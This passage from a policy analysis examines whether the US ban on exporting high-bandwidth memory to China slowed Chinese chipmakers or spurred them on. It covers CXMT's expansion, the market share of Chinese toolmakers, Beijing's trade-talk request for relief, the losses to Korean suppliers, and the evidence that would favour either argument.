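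Other memory makers did at least as well. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's operating margin was about 70%, compared with 73% at SK Hynix, 81% at Samsung and 84% at Micron. AI companies' demand for memory would have caused a shortage even without American controls. The shortage might have been slightly worse without the HBM ban, since the Korean makers would have needed more wafers to make HBM for China.

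The DRAM shortage affects how soon China can make HBM. Sherri Wang notes in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (2026) that CXMT's profits from the shortage give it more to spend on HBM. If CXMT now advances quickly, high DRAM prices will explain some of the progress that critics attribute to the export ban.

### Chinese toolmakers

The evidence that the controls backfired is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for memory. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, despite years of state support. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40%.

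Subsidies alone do not easily explain such a sharp change, because they had begun long before. But the gains were probably mostly in equipment for older chips, according to the same article. American companies can still sell much of that equipment to China. Fear of future bans, along with pressure from Beijing, may therefore have helped Chinese toolmakers more than the existing bans did.

Comparing types of tools supports this. Chinese companies have made the least commercial progress in lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. Shivakumar and colleagues cite a report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, partly from old ASML parts, but Epoch AI does not expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030. A ban can make a government try harder, but it doesn't make the engineering easier. In bonding, which the US does not restrict,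 Chinese companies have developed their own machines while still buying from Besi.

The controls have also delayed CXMT. TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) reports that American suppliers began withdrawing staff from CXMT's factories in mid-February 2025, after BIS tightened the definition of advanced DRAM. TrendForce expected lower output and disruption to CXMT's plans for 2025 and 2026. But CXMT kept expanding, so the damage was smaller than at Jinhua.

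The worst shortages may still be ahead. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. If so, its progress so far has relied on stockpiled tools and is weak evidence of how well Chinese tools will replace them.

### Beijing's request in the trade talks

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted relief from the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington this ahead of a possible summit between Trump and Xi, according to Deccan Herald's *China wants US to relax AI chip export controls for trade deal*. The two governments had already agreed to remove restrictions imposed since 2 April 2025 (RANE, 2025), but the HBM ban was older, so Beijing would have needed a separate concession.

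Supporters of the ban saw China's request for relief as proof that the ban was working, reasoning that a government would not ask its rival to end a policy that was helping it. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an unnamed insider who called relief "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". Gregory Allen of CSIS said that allowing the sales would amount to helping Huawei make better AI chips, according to *Trump strikes “wild” deal making US firms pay 15% tax* (2025).

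A commentary in UnHerd drew a different lesson from the request, arguing that people often overstate the effect of export controls and understate their cost to the West. Critics can add that Beijing may want foreign memory now and independence later. Beijing could also have raised HBM as a bargaining demand it was prepared to drop.

The request is good evidence that China was short of HBM, or expected to be. It is much weaker evidence of when China will make its own. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would not have let unlimited imports compete with CXMT. It could have let Huawei buy Korean stacks for a few years, then restricted imports as CXMT improved. For Beijing, that might have been better than either a complete ban or free trade.

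China has not obtained relief from the US ban, which was still in force in early December 2026. Beijing has kept the trade truce going anyway. It suspended its own ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in November 2025 and extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said China was being patient but still had "many options".

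### The effect on Korean and American suppliers

Samsung lost the most from the ban, since China had provided 20% to 30% of its HBM revenue. TrendForce had predicted that the suppliers would respond by making more HBM for Nvidia's H20 or more ordinary DRAM. H20 demand was only temporary, but ordinary DRAM became extremely profitable. All three suppliers have replaced the lost sales, because their HBM capacity for 2026 is sold out.

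The ban could cost foreign memory makers such as Samsung more once the shortage ends, because Chinese designers may by then have built their chips around CXMT's memory. If Huawei's processors need the custom HBM that Wang and colleagues expect, Samsung could not win the business back just by offering a better standard stack.

How much of this loss the ban caused depends on what Beijing would have done without it. Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it would eventually have tried to move buyers to Chinese memory anyway. Without the ban, the Korean companies could probably have made several years of sales before then. But those sales would also have helped Huawei compete with Nvidia, the Korean companies' biggest HBM customer.

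CXMT is a larger threat to foreign memory makers in ordinary DRAM than in high-bandwidth memory. Wang and colleagues expect it to add 235,000 wafers a month of capacity from 2026 to 2028, as much as Micron and more than Samsung or SK Hynix. Most of that will be for ordinary DRAM, which foreign companies can still sell in China. A CSIS study cited by Shivakumar and colleagues found that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year, but much less than they would have if Chinese chipmakers were not replacing American tools.

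### What would have happened without the ban

Nobody can observe what China would have done had it kept its access to HBM, and before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Shivakumar and colleagues note that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the US imposed controls. But those controls came in October, so they can explain very little of the full-year fall.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that it is too early to call the chip controls a failure, partly because Chinese companies had time to stockpile HBM. The same stockpile makes it too early to say that the HBM ban has backfired. Huawei had Samsung's memory throughout 2025, so it was neither badly short of HBM nor dependent on CXMT. The shortage and the dependence on CXMT became much greater only in 2026.

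Products that stayed on sale provide a partial substitute for the missing comparison.

| Product | Could China buy it abroad? | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | Yes | CXMT has about 10% of the world market |
| Older kinds of logic chip | Mostly yes | About half of world capacity |
| AI chips | Some models | Expected to supply half its own market in 2026 |
| HBM | Not since December 2024 | About 1% of world supply in 2026 |
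| EUV machines | No | A reported prototype |

China is strongest where foreign products stayed on sale, so it does not need a ban to build an industry. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) cites Chinese experts who credit the huge home market for phones, computers and cars, which lets companies test and improve new chips in millions of devices. CXMT started mass-producing DRAM in 2019 and reached the newest phone memory seven years later, while competing with Samsung in China.

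However, the table does not show that bans slow China down, because Washington restricts the products that are hardest to make, and China would probably be furthest behind in those anyway. Fear of American controls may also have helped Chinese companies in markets the controls did not cover. Shivakumar and colleagues say that buyers of older chips are switching to Chinese suppliers partly because the US might restrict those chips next.

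AI chips are the most useful comparison because Washington restricted them and then reopened sales. When Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing limited purchases and told companies to favour Chinese chips. This suggests that lifting the HBM ban now would not undo whatever push the ban has given to self-sufficiency. It does not show that China would have pursued self-sufficiency as strongly if HBM sales had never been restricted.

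### Evidence that would favour either argument

The clearest evidence will come when the price of ordinary DRAM falls. If CXMT then moves many more wafers to HBM and earns a good return from Chinese customers, the captive market will have contributed to the expansion. If it expands HBM only under government pressure or at a loss, state policy will be the better explanation.

If CXMT raises its HBM output after 2027 on new lines with mostly Chinese tools, at yields close to Korean ones, the controls will have helped create Chinese suppliers of the equipment they were meant to deny it. If its output stalls once its stockpiled foreign tools are all in use, or if it trails Korean makers by more at HBM4 than at HBM3E, that would favour the argument that the controls delay China.

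A change in American policy would be even more informative. If BIS allowed Korean HBM into China and Beijing did not restrict it, Chinese chip designers could choose between Korean memory and CXMT's. A collapse in CXMT's orders would show that the ban had been protecting it. If designers kept buying from CXMT at similar prices, its memory would have become good enough to compete without that protection.
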